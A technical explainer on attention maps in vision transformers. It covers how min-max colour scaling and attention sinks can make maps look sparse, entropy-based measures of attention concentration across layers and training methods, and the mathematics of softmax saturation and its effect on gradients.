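# Attention sparsity and the interpretability of attention maps in vision transformers

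## What an attention map of a vision transformer shows

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a set of small square patches. Its layers pass information between patches through attention, an operation that gives every patch a weight and adds up the patches' contributions in proportion to those weights. An attention map shows these weights on the image's grid of patches, with brighter squares for larger weights. The model already computes the weights when it processes an image, so making a map takes almost no extra computation, and many people use these maps to judge which parts of an image a model relied on.

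In many maps, one or two squares are bright, often in plain background, and everything else is dark. Attention sparsity is the degree to which a few patches (or other elements inside the model) hold most of the weight. The model may have made little use of the dark patches, but their weights can also follow the outline of an object quite well and still be too small to see on the colour scale. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the model computes the weights and how plotting software turns them into colours.

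### Patches, tokens and layers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies the transformer, by then the standard type of network for text, to images with as few changes as possible. The paper's ViT-B/16 model ("B" for the Base size, 16 for the side of a patch in pixels) cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to get a vector, also of 768 numbers, and adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. The result is a token, which represents the patch from then on.

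The model adds a class token to the 196 patch tokens. The class token has no pixels of its own and starts from the same learned vector for every image. The classifier at the end of the model takes only the final state of this token as input, so anything in the image that affects the prediction has to reach the class token.

The 197 tokens pass through 12 layers, and each layer has two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

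$$z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

Here $z_\ell$ is the array of token vectors after layer $\ell$, and LN is a normalisation that brings each vector to a common scale. MSA, multi-head self-attention, moves information between tokens. The MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. The added terms at the end of both lines are the residual connection, through which each step adds its result to its input vector. The class token therefore carries its earlier state through every layer whatever the attention weights are, and a map of the weights does not show how large the addition was relative to that earlier state.

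### Scores, weights and heads

In the attention step the model multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows into the first. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the operation in one line:

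$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ offsets the growth of the dot products as the vectors get longer. Each entry of $QK^T/\sqrt{d}$ is an attention score, also called a logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns the scores $s_{ij}$ of query $i$ into attention weights:

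$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

For each query, every token has a weight above zero and the weights sum to 1, so a patch can gain weight only if other tokens lose it. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 2.7, and adding 4 multiplies it by about 55. The weights then multiply the value vectors, so a patch with a large weight still contributes little if its value vector is short.

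Terminology varies. In *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, a tutorial for the Keras software library, Gosthipaty and Paul (2022) use "attention scores" for the numbers after softmax. Anyone who takes numbers from someone else's code should check whether they are from before or after softmax.

Each layer of ViT-B/16 runs the attention operation in 12 parallel heads. Each head has its own learned matrices and works with vectors of 768 / 12 = 64 numbers, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 8. It produces a 197 by 197 matrix of attention weights, with one row per query. The layer then joins the outputs of the 12 heads and mixes them with another learned matrix. The model has 12 layers, so it produces 144 matrices of attention weights for a single image.

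### From one row to a picture

A simple attention map shows one row of one attention matrix, usually the class token's row in the last layer. One reason for this choice is that the classifier uses only the class token's final state, and in the last layer the patches can affect that state only through the class token's row in each head. The other 196 rows of that layer do not affect the prediction. However, each patch token has already taken in information from other patches in the eleven earlier layers, so a bright square marks a token's position but corresponds only loosely to the pixels there.

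The code in Hugging Face's *visualize attention*, a copy of a script that Facebook wrote for its DINO models, makes the picture in a few lines. For ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels the steps are:

1. Take the 197 weights of the class token's row and drop the first, which is the class token's weight on itself.
2. Arrange the remaining 196 weights in 14 rows of 14.
3. Enlarge the grid 16 times, so that each weight fills a block of 16 by 16 pixels and the map has the size of the image.
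4. Save the result as a colour picture, one for each head.

The last step also rescales the weights, although no line of the script asks for it. The script passes no colour limits to Matplotlib, the Python plotting library, and Matplotlib then takes the smallest and largest values in the array as the ends of the colour range. This is min-max scaling:

$$a' = \frac{a - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

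The smallest weight becomes 0 and gets the darkest colour, the largest becomes 1 and gets the brightest, and the rest fall in between in proportion.

Min-max scaling discards the absolute size of the weights. If the class token puts 90% of its weight on itself and 10% on the patches, the picture is identical to one in which the patches share all of the weight in the same proportions. Scaling can also make a nearly even row misleading. If all weights lie between 0.0050 and 0.0052, it stretches that narrow range over the full range of colours and makes negligible differences look like a pattern.

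### The DINO maps

The expectation that such pictures explain a model owes a great deal to Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), who presented DINO in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. DINO trains a vision transformer without labels. Two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's. The student gets large and small crops, the teacher only large ones, and the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. The training signal enters at the class token. (DINOv2, the successor, adds a second training signal at individual patches, as *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes.)

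After this training, the class token's maps in the last layer had the shapes of objects. Different heads picked out different objects or parts of objects, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. Caron and colleagues reduced each map to a mask of its most heavily weighted patches and compared the masks with the annotated objects in PASCAL VOC12, a standard collection of photographs. They measured the match by Jaccard similarity, the area that mask and object share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. On a scale of 0 to 100, the small model ViT-S/16 scored 45.9 with DINO, 27.3 after ordinary training with labels, and 22.0 with random weights. Three other label-free methods scored between 46.3 and 47.8, so the effect is not specific to DINO.

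These results are good evidence that the maps contain the layout of a scene, and the review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) still cites them for that. The results do not establish whether a map explains a prediction. Overlap with annotated objects measures plausibility, the degree to which a map matches what people find relevant in the image. It cannot measure faithfulness, the degree to which a map ranks patches by their effect on the model's output. The DINO model that produced the pictures had no class prediction to explain. The model trained with labels did predict classes, but its maps overlapped with objects only 5.3 points more than those of an untrained network.

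The stronger reading spread anyway. Gosthipaty and Paul write that the weights "determine which part of the image is important", and they illustrate this with DINO because, they say, it gives better heat maps than the alternatives.

### Choices behind a published map

ViT-B/16 produces 28,368 attention rows for each image, 144 of which have the class token as the query. A printed map shows one of these rows or some combination of them, and readers cannot tell which from the picture alone.

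The layer matters because heads behave differently at different depths. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head's attention reaches. In the early layers, some heads attend to much of the image while others attend mostly to patches near the query patch. In the second half of the network, most heads attend widely. To make their pictures of "attention", they averaged the heads in each layer of a larger model, ViT-L/16, and multiplied the resulting matrices from all layers together, a method called attention rollout. These pictures therefore show a different quantity from the DINO maps, although both are called attention.

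An attention map can show a single head or an average over heads. Averaging can hide a head that follows the object, but a single head leaves out most of what the layer does. Caron and colleagues showed the best head of each model when they visually compared DINO with ordinary training. This is a fair way to show what the maps can contain, but an arbitrary head in another model, such as head 0, will not necessarily give a similar map.

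The query is usually the class token, but Caron and colleagues also made maps with single patches as the query, and these too separated one object from another. Some vision transformers have no class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a classifier on the average of the final patch tokens worked about as well as one on the class token once they had adjusted the learning rate. The recipe above cannot be used on a model of that type, because it starts from the class token's row.

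The DINO attention maps look sharp partly because their grid is fine. Caron and colleagues used images of 480 by 480 pixels and patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives a grid of 60 by 60 patches. A 14 by 14 map has about one eighteenth as many patches and would look coarse even if the model were just as good at finding objects.

The DINO script sets the colour scale separately for each head, so the same bright yellow can stand for a weight of 0.6 in one picture and 0.01 in the next. Gosthipaty and Paul lay the coloured map over the photograph at 60% opacity, which mixes the photograph's brightness into the colours.

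### A worked example

In an invented example, an image shows an object that covers 20 of the 196 patches. In the class token's row of one attention head, each object patch has a score of 3, 175 background patches have a score of 0, and one background patch, the outlier, has a score of 7. Such outliers also occur in real vision transformers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists background patches with little information as the ones that draw excessive attention in these models.

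For simplicity, the softmax runs over the 196 patches only. Including the class token's own score would shrink all the patch weights by the same factor, so their relative sizes in the map would not change. The exponentials are $e^0 = 1$, $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^7 \approx 1096.6$, and their sum over all patches is 175 + 401.7 + 1096.6 ≈ 1673.3. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the weights.

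| Patches | Number | Score | Weight of each | Weight of the group | Each after min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 175 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Object | 20 | 3 | 0.012 | 0.240 | 0.017 |
| Outlier | 1 | 7 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 1 |

An even split would give every patch a weight of 1/196, or about 0.005. Each object patch has more than twice that weight and 20 times the weight of an ordinary background patch. Together, the object patches hold almost a quarter of the total. This head separates the object from the ordinary background perfectly.

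Almost none of this is visible in the picture, which shows one bright square in the background and 195 squares that look the same. Min-max scaling puts the object patches at 0.017 of the colour range. With 256 shades, they get the fifth-darkest and the background gets the darkest, a difference that is very hard to see. Matplotlib's *Colormap Normalization* plots data with the same structure, a low hump with a tall spike on it, and a linear colour scale makes only the spike visible.

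## Measuring how concentrated the attention is in each layer

Min-max scaling hides how concentrated the attention weights are, but several simple measures can be calculated from the weights themselves. Each reduces one query's row of attention weights in one head to a single number, so heads, layers and models can be compared.

### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the largest weight. In the worked example it is 0.655, which is 128 times the 1/196 each patch would get if attention were spread evenly. This measure doesn't show how the remaining 0.345 is divided among the other 195 patches. It could be spread evenly, or nearly all of it could be on one patch.

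Attention entropy uses the whole row. Aizawa and Igaue (2026), in *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning*, define it for query $i$ as

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

The entropy is 0 when one patch holds all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ patches share the weight equally. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. For 196 patches, the maximum is 5.28 nats. Many papers divide the entropy by its maximum to get a value between 0 and 1.

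In the worked example, the outlier contributes 0.28 nats to the entropy, the 20 object patches 1.06 and the 175 background patches 0.78. The total is 2.115 nats, or 0.40 of the maximum. The outlier holds most of the weight but adds the least to the entropy, which mainly reflects how many patches share the remaining weight.

The exponential of the entropy, $e^{H}$, is the effective number of patches, meaning the number that would give the same entropy if they shared the weight equally. Here it is about 8.3. This value reflects one very large weight and many small ones, so it does not correspond to a particular group of eight patches in the image.

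A more concrete measure is the smallest number of patches that together hold a given share of the weight.

| Share of the weight | Patches needed | Which patches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | the outlier |
| 80% | 14 | the outlier and 13 object patches |
| 90% | 29 | the outlier, the whole object and 8 background patches |
| 95% | 113 | the same and 84 more background patches |

Whether this row counts as sparse depends on what share of the attention weight must be covered. A single patch holds half of the weight, but covering 95% takes more than half of the patches in the image.

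Entropy has a similar setting. Aizawa and Igaue also use Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$H_{i,\alpha} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \ln \sum_j a_{ij}^{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary Shannon entropy. Higher orders give more influence to large weights. At $\alpha = 2$, the effective number of patches in the worked example is 2.3 instead of 8.3, and at very high orders it falls to 1.5 because only the largest weight still affects it.

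### Choices that change the result

A single token can dominate the entropy. Without the outlier, the other 195 patches of the worked example would have an entropy of 0.81 of the maximum and an effective number of 71. The head separates object from background equally well with or without the outlier. One therefore cannot tell from low entropy whether a head has picked out an object or put its weight on one patch of plain background.

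The class token's weight on itself can have an equally large effect. If that weight were 90% and the patches shared the other 10% in the proportions of the worked example, the entropy over all 197 tokens would be 0.10 of the maximum. The entropy over the patches alone, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1, would be 0.40 of its own maximum. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, leave out the class token and rescale the patch weights this way.

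Some authors transform the attention weights before measuring them. *Demystify Self-Attention in Vision Transformers from a Semantic Perspective* (2022) applies min-max scaling to each row and then computes an "attention focus index". The scaled values no longer sum to 1, so the index is not an entropy in the usual sense. A higher index means that a head attends to fewer patches. Its values cannot be compared with those of other studies.

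The order of averaging and computing entropy matters most when a study covers many heads or images. The entropy of an average row is never lower than the average of the rows' entropies. If one head puts all its weight on one patch and another puts all its weight on a different patch, each head's row has entropy 0, but the average of the two rows has entropy $\ln 2$.

Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, compared the entropy of single heads' attention maps with that of the averaged map. They used the class token's maps in the last layer of a large model they had trained with the DINOv2 method and register tokens, which are extra tokens without image content. The average entropy of the 16 heads was 0.884 of the maximum, and the entropy of the averaged map was 0.927. On a grid of 196 patches, these values correspond to about 106 and 133 effective patches. When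 they added training terms that steer heads towards different regions, the average for single heads fell to 0.749, but the averaged map only fell to 0.917, so averaged maps alone would have shown little of the change.

### Concentration is not the same as distance

Many studies of depth report mean attention distance instead of entropy. For a query patch $i$ it is

$$D_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\delta(i,j)$$

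where $\delta(i,j)$ is the distance between two patches on the grid. Santiago Toledo and Martínez divide this distance by the grid's diagonal and average $D_i$ over all query patches. The class token has no place on the grid, so the measure applies only to patches as queries.

Four imaginary heads on a 14 by 14 grid show how little the two measures have to do with each other.

| Where each query patch puts its weight | Entropy (share of maximum) | Mean distance (share of diagonal) |
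|---|---|---|
| All on itself | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly on a block of 5 by 5 patches around it, away from the edges | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| All on one patch seven columns away | 0 | 0.38 |
| Evenly on all patches | 1 | 0.40 |

The last two heads have almost the same mean distance, although one attends to a single patch and the other to the whole image. Finding "global" attention in deep layers therefore does not show that attention there is diffuse.

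Mean distance also hides how a head's attention is spread across distances. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that a single number averages out many spatial details, and they replace it with a list of attention strengths, one for each number of steps from the query patch. This list can distinguish a head that attends to a ring of patches at middle distance from one that divides its attention between the query patch and a far corner.

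### Depth in a standard supervised model

In *Rethinking the Self-Attention in Vision Transformers*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2021) report that most of DeiT-Base's attention matrices, when averaged over images, were sparse in the early layers and more evenly filled in the deeper ones. They averaged the matrices of each of the model's 144 heads over 1,281,168 training images. The queries were the 196 patches, without the class token. DeiT-Base is the same size as ViT-B/16 and was trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet-1k.

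Many of the early heads attend by position. One puts most of its weight on the patch directly below the query patch, or on the class token if there is no patch below. Another attends to the neighbours on the same row and column. In one head of the first layer, every query attends strongly to the class token. Deeper heads tend to attend by content. In Kim and colleagues' example, the queries attend to the most prominent object in the image, some to all of it and some to part of it.

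A head of this last type looks diffuse after averaging even if it is sharp on every image, because the object is in a different place each time. Suppose the row of the worked example occurred in many photographs, with the object and the outlier in random positions. Each row would have an entropy of 0.40 of the maximum, but in their average every patch would have a weight of about 1/196 and the entropy would be close to the maximum. A head that always attends to the patch below the query stays sharp in the average, because each query's target is in the same place in every image.

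The averaged matrices thus support only half of the claim about depth. The entropy of an average is at least the average entropy of the rows that went into it, so a sharp average can only come from sharp rows. A diffuse average can come from diffuse rows or from sharp rows that focus on different positions. Kim and colleagues also min-max scaled each matrix before judging it by eye, which makes matrices look emptier than they are.

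*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022) averages the entropies of each head's attention distributions instead of averaging the weights first. In DeiT, some heads in the lower layers were very focused, while most heads in the higher layers were very broad. The differences between heads almost disappeared in the last three layers. Deeper heads in DeiT are therefore more diffuse on individual images, and the pattern in the averaged matrices is not only due to objects appearing in different places across images.

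### How few tokens a patch needs

Kim and colleagues also tested how much of the attention in DeiT-Base could be removed. For each query they ranked the tokens by average weight, kept the highest and blocked the rest, then trained the model further with this fixed mask. With 95% of the entries blocked, each query could attend to about 9 of the 197 tokens, and accuracy on ImageNet-1k fell by less than 2 points. Random masks did worse than masks based on the averages or on a simple block of neighbours, so the choice of tokens mattered as well as their number.

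One type of mask kept just enough tokens to reach a fixed share of the average weight. At a 30% share, it kept about 3 of 197 tokens for the head that attends to the patch below and about 43 for the content-based head.

This experiment is good evidence that patches can exchange information through few connections. It does not show that the original DeiT-Base used only nine tokens, because the model was trained further with the mask and could adapt to it. The masks also left the class token's row and column open in every head, so the class token could still attend to all patches. A typical attention map displays the class token's row, so the experiment gives no reason to treat the dark areas of such a map as irrelevant.

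### Repeating patterns in the later layers

The class token's maps look different. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared ViT-B/16 models from six training methods and averaged the class token's maps over 5,000 ImageNet images. Two of the models were trained with outside supervision, one from class labels and the other, CLIP, from image captions. From the middle layers on, the maps of both showed what Walmer and colleagues call sparse repeating patterns, in which the same few patches, with no apparent meaning, had strong weights across heads and layers. Maps with patches as queries showed such patterns too.

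The patterns also appeared in maps of single images, and the positions of the strong patches differed from one image to the next, so the patterns are not a product of averaging. *HERO* (2025) gives related evidence for CLIP's base-size model. The class token's maps in layers 1 to 6 closely resembled one another, as did those in layers 7 to 12, with a clear break between the two groups.

DINO and MoCo v3, which learns in a similar way, had no such patterns in their later layers. Their averaged maps were blobs in the centre. On single images the heads follow objects, so Walmer and colleagues attribute the blobs to photographers' habit of putting the subject in the middle. MAE and BEiT, which learn to reconstruct hidden parts of images, had more varied maps.

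To measure the difference, Walmer and colleagues made a mask from the patches that hold 60% of the class token's weight and compared it with the outlines of annotated objects. The overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in all six models, then dropped around the middle of the network in the two models with repeating patterns. The outlier in the worked example would cause such a drop, because it alone holds more than 60% of the weight and the mask would contain one background patch and none of the object.

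The few bright patches that Walmer and colleagues saw in late layers seem to contradict the broad attention in DeiT's late layers. This may be partly because their supervised model was pretrained on ImageNet21k and DeiT was not. They also judged sparsity from pictures and did not report entropy, and the two measures can disagree. If ten patches evenly share 20% of the weight and the other 186 evenly share 80%, the map shows ten bright squares on a black background after min-max scaling, but the entropy is 0.97 of the maximum. The patterns they saw may well lie on top of broad attention.

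Work on CLIP suggests the same. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) replaces softmax in the last layer or layers with a function that can set attention weights to exactly zero. This improved the labelling of image regions, and the gain was largest where patches had spread their attention over regions of other classes.

Patch size also seems to affect the attention maps. With patches of 32 pixels, CLIP's maps showed mostly centred blobs, and those of supervised models showed weaker repeating patterns with some attention to objects. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the repeating patterns may be a sign of overfitting, but they base this on three models with coarse grids and did not test it directly.

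### The effect of the training method

How broadly a head attends can depend on the training method as well as the head's depth. In the study by Xie and colleagues, MoCo v3 was much like DeiT, with focused heads in low layers and broad ones in high layers. SimMIM, a model of the same size that learned to fill in masked parts of images, had both focused and broad heads in every layer. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) also found broader and more global attention in a very small MoCo v3 model than in an MAE model of the same size.

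The change with depth isn't always in one direction either. Walmer and colleagues found that mean attention distance starts fairly high in all their models and dips around layers 3 to 6. It then rises again in the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3 models but stays lower in MAE and BEiT. *Growing to See* (2026) reports a similar dip in both entropy and distance at the same depth for versions of DINOv3 that gain layers during training.

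Santiago Toledo and Martínez changed the training recipe and kept the architecture fixed. They trained a small model with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and 64 patches on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images. The baseline recipe used only random cropping and flipping. The modern recipe added AutoAugment, which alters colours and shapes; CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels; and label smoothing, which makes the target labels less certain.

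With the baseline recipe, the entropy of the 64 heads ranged from 0.551 to 0.958 of the maximum, without a clear trend across layers. With the modern recipe, it ranged from 0.047 to 0.975. The lowest value, which corresponds to about 1.2 effective patches, came from a head in layer 1, where several other heads also had low entropy. In deeper layers, the heads gradually broadened until they resembled the baseline heads.

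The next experiment used models trained with every combination of the three techniques. In all four models with CutMix, the most concentrated head had an entropy of 0.106 or less. In the four without it, no head had an entropy below 0.551. CutMix and AutoAugment each raised accuracy from 48.5% to about 55% when used alone, but only CutMix produced concentrated heads, so a model's accuracy can improve without its attention becoming sparser.

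They propose that CutMix favours early heads that attend to small neighbourhoods because it forces the model to recognise objects from fragments. This is plausible, and the two groups of models are widely separated. But the model has only 2.4 million parameters, and each condition used only one random seed. DeiT's training also includes CutMix, which might help explain its focused early heads, though no experiment at that scale has tested this.

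### Differences within one layer

Attention can also be more concentrated for some queries than for others in the same layer. In DeiT-S, a smaller version of DeiT, Aizawa and Igaue found lower entropy for patches on objects than for background patches. They concluded that patches with low entropy matter more for the prediction and removed the others to save computation.

The results give this idea only modest support. When 70% of the patches were kept at each pruning step, the model correctly classified 86.14% of the images in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 86.46% when patches were ranked by attention weight and 86.74% for the full model. Some orders of Rényi entropy did slightly better than attention weight, but the best order changed with the dataset and the number of patches kept.

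### Which claim about depth holds where

Attention does not become sparser with depth in DeiT, but in some other supervised models the class-token maps look sparser in later layers.

| Model | Query | What the authors averaged | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base (Kim and colleagues) | Patches | Weights, over images | Sparse early, spread out later; the later part says little about single images |
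| DeiT and MoCo v3, base size (Xie and colleagues) | Each head as a whole | Entropies | Some focused heads early, mostly broad heads later |
| SimMIM, base size (Xie and colleagues) | Each head as a whole | Entropies | Focused and broad heads in all layers |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 and CLIP (Walmer and colleagues) | Class token and patches | Weights over images, checked on single images | A few strong patches from the middle layers on |
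| DINO and MoCo v3 (Walmer and colleagues) | Class token | Weights over images, checked on single images | Maps follow objects in the last layers |
| Small model with CutMix (Santiago Toledo and Martínez) | Patches | Entropies | Some very concentrated heads in layer 1, broader heads later |
| Small model with the baseline recipe (Santiago Toledo and Martínez) | Patches | Entropies | No clear trend |

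To measure how concentrated a particular map is, it is safest to take the class token's row in each head, remove the token's weight on itself, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and compute the entropy before averaging over heads or images. It helps to report the largest weight alongside the entropy, because a few strong patches can make a map look empty even when most of the weight is spread widely. Almost empty maps are common in the late layers of a supervised ViT-B/16. One would be unusual in the last layer of DINO, and it would be worth ruling out an error in the plotting code before interpreting it.

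## How softmax saturation empties a map

A row of attention weights has low entropy when its scores differ a great deal. Softmax divides every exponential in a row by the same sum, and that sum cancels in the ratio of two weights:

$$\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ik}}} = e^{s_{ij}-s_{ik}}$$

Adding the same number to every score therefore leaves the weights unchanged, and equal differences in score produce equal ratios of weight. In the worked example, each object patch scores 3 higher than an ordinary background patch and so gets 20 times its weight. The outlier scores 4 higher than an object patch and gets 55 times its weight.

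### How large a lead one patch needs

Suppose one of 196 patches holds 90% of the weight. The other 195 share 10%, so the lightest of them holds at most 0.1/195. The heaviest patch then has at least 195 × 9 = 1755 times the weight of the lightest, and the scores must span a range of at least

$$\ln(195 \times 9) \approx 7.5$$

This range is enough only if the other 195 patches all have the same score. In the worked example, the object patches also take some of the weight, so the outlier would need a score of about 8.6 to reach 90%. The minimum range is 5.3 for half of the weight and 9.9 for 99%.

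A guarantee in the other direction uses the gap $\Delta$ between the highest score and the second highest. Yoshihara (2026), in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, gives it for a row of $T$ tokens whose largest weight is $p_1$:

$$1 - p_1 \le (T-1)\,e^{-\Delta}$$

The bound holds because each of the other $T-1$ weights is at most $e^{-\Delta}$ times $p_1$, and $p_1$ is at most 1. With 196 patches, a gap of 10 leaves less than 0.9% of the weight for the other 195 combined. The bound is useless at small gaps. In the worked example, the outlier scores 4 above the object patches, which gives a limit of 3.6 on the remaining share, while the true share is 0.345. Once the gap is large enough for saturation, each one-unit increase in the gap divides the limit on the remaining weight by 2.7.

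### Temperature

Temperature is a number that divides all scores before the softmax. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)*, write it as $\theta$:

$$\text{softmax}_\theta(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\theta}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\theta}}$$

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ in the attention formula is a fixed temperature of this kind. Lowering the temperature lowers the entropy but leaves the order of the patches unchanged. At a temperature of 2, the outlier in the worked example would hold 11% of the weight and the object 30%. At 0.5, the outlier would hold 99.3% and the object 0.7%.

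At a temperature of zero, the patch with the highest score receives all the attention weight. Veličković and colleagues advise against this for trained models, because accuracy drops whenever the wrong item has the highest score. In the worked example, only the outlier would have any weight.

### Concentrated attention and a linear colour scale

Two faults make the map in the worked example look empty. The head puts two thirds of its weight on one patch, and the linear colour scale then hides most of the rest. When the softmax weights go into the min-max formula, the common sum cancels again:

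$$a'_j = \frac{e^{s_j - s_{\min}} - 1}{e^{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} - 1}$$

A patch's colour thus depends only on its own score and on the highest and lowest scores in the row. For an object patch, the formula gives 19.1/1095.6, or 1.7% of the colour range, although the object's patches together hold 24% of the weight.

The next table varies the outlier's score and keeps all other scores as they were.

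| Outlier's score | Outlier's weight | Weight of the whole object | Object patch on the colour range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.205 | 0.554 | 0.129 |
| 7 | 0.655 | 0.240 | 0.017 |
| 9 | 0.934 | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

With an outlier score of 5, the head gives more than half of its weight to the object, but the map shows the object at only 13% of the colour range. A different display would mostly fix this. With a score of 12, the object gets 0.25% of the weight. A different display could still show its outline, but the object would contribute almost nothing to the head's output unless its value vectors were very long.

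Heads are typically less concentrated than the one in the worked example. Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, studied the class token's attention row in six public image classifiers at 224 pixels. For each image, layer and head, he measured the top patch's lead, which is its score minus the logarithm of the other patches' mean exponentiated score. The median lead was between 1.75 and 2.52, depending on the model, compared with 5.9 in the worked example. With 196 patches, a lead in that range gives the top patch about 3% to 6% of the patch weight.

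Even so, a map of a head like this would be mostly dark. With a lead of 1.75, the average weight of the other patches is 17% of the top weight, and with a lead of 2.52 it is 8%. Min-max scaling places that average at most 17% or 8% of the way up the colour range. A dark map is therefore weak evidence of saturation without a check of the weights themselves. But the medians do not rule out saturation in individual heads, because they cover all layers and heads.

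### Why gradients vanish near a one-hot row

A one-hot row has one weight of 1 and zeros everywhere else. Softmax can only approach this state, but training already becomes difficult close to it. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all weights with respect to all scores, is

$$J = \text{diag}(p) - pp^{T}$$

where $p$ is the row of weights. Its entries are

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_i} = p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = -p_i p_j \quad (i \ne j)$$

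When $p_1$ is close to 1, all the other weights are close to 0, and so is the factor $1-p_1$. Every entry of the matrix contains at least one of these small factors, so small changes to the scores barely change the weights. The loss therefore provides almost no gradient for correcting the scores.

In the worked example, the derivative of the outlier's weight with respect to its own score is 0.226, close to the maximum of 0.25. If the outlier's score were 12, the derivative would be 0.0035. So the original row gives an almost empty map even though its gradients are far from vanishing.

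The gradient for a single score shows why a neglected patch has difficulty recovering. If $u_j$ is the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to the weight of patch $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = p_j\left(u_j - \sum_k p_k u_k\right)$$

The factor $p_j$ keeps the gradient small for a patch with little attention weight, even if more attention to it would reduce the loss. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that an early wrong match can become permanent in this way. Early in the training of a 270-million-parameter language model, they cut the learning rate for queries and keys in the upper layers to a quarter of its normal value. Attention there stayed broad for longer, and final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 26.8 to 26.3. Halving the learning rate of the whole model made perplexity much worse, so slower learning in general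 does not explain the gain. They did not test vision models.

Saturation blocks only the gradient that passes through the scores. The value vector of the favoured patch still receives a gradient in proportion to its large weight, and the residual connection carries gradients past the attention step. Training can therefore keep changing the information a saturated head takes from a patch long after the head's attention weights have almost stopped changing.

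Very even attention can also slow learning. With 196 equal weights, the derivative of each weight with respect to its own score is only 0.005. Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024) found a case between these extremes in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*. They trained small vision transformers on pictures made of two digits and two items of clothing, where the digits determined which item the model had to classify. Many models learned to classify clothing but took hundreds of epochs to learn the rule about the digits, and some had not learned it after 1000. Their attention lay on the wrong tokens and was neither one-hot nor even, so a head that has stopped learning is not necessarily saturated. Starting with a low temperature and slowly raising it to the normal value helped.

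Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) warn in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* that a low temperature makes the weights too sensitive to the scores. Gradients can still vanish at low temperature. A small change in the scores can swap most of the weight between two patches that are almost tied for the highest score, but once one of them has a clear lead, the weights hardly move. The paper bounds the norm of the Jacobian at temperature $\theta$ by $1/(4\theta)$. That bound is correct for a single entry, but the norm of the whole matrix reaches $1/(2\theta)$ when two patches share all the weight equally.

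### Why scores grow during training

A score depends on the lengths of the query and key vectors and on the angle between them:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert q_i \rVert \, \lVert k_j \rVert \cos\phi_{ij}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In ViT-B/16, where $\sqrt{d}$ is 8, a score lies between plus and minus one eighth of the product of the query's and key's lengths. For a query's scores to span a range of 7.5, its length times that of the longest key must be at least 30. This is not unusual, since the lengths of two vectors of 64 numbers with a typical size of 1 have a product of about 64. The query and key must also point in similar directions for the score to be high.

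Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, point out that query length and key length have different effects. A longer query multiplies all scores in its row, as a lower temperature would. Doubling the length of the class token's query in the worked example would raise the outlier's weight to 99.3%. A longer key changes one token's scores for every query and draws more weight from all queries that point in a similar direction. Such keys are one source of peaks in a map. Peaks that recur across queries can also be described as attention sinks, which are tokens that draw much attention from most queries whatever their content.

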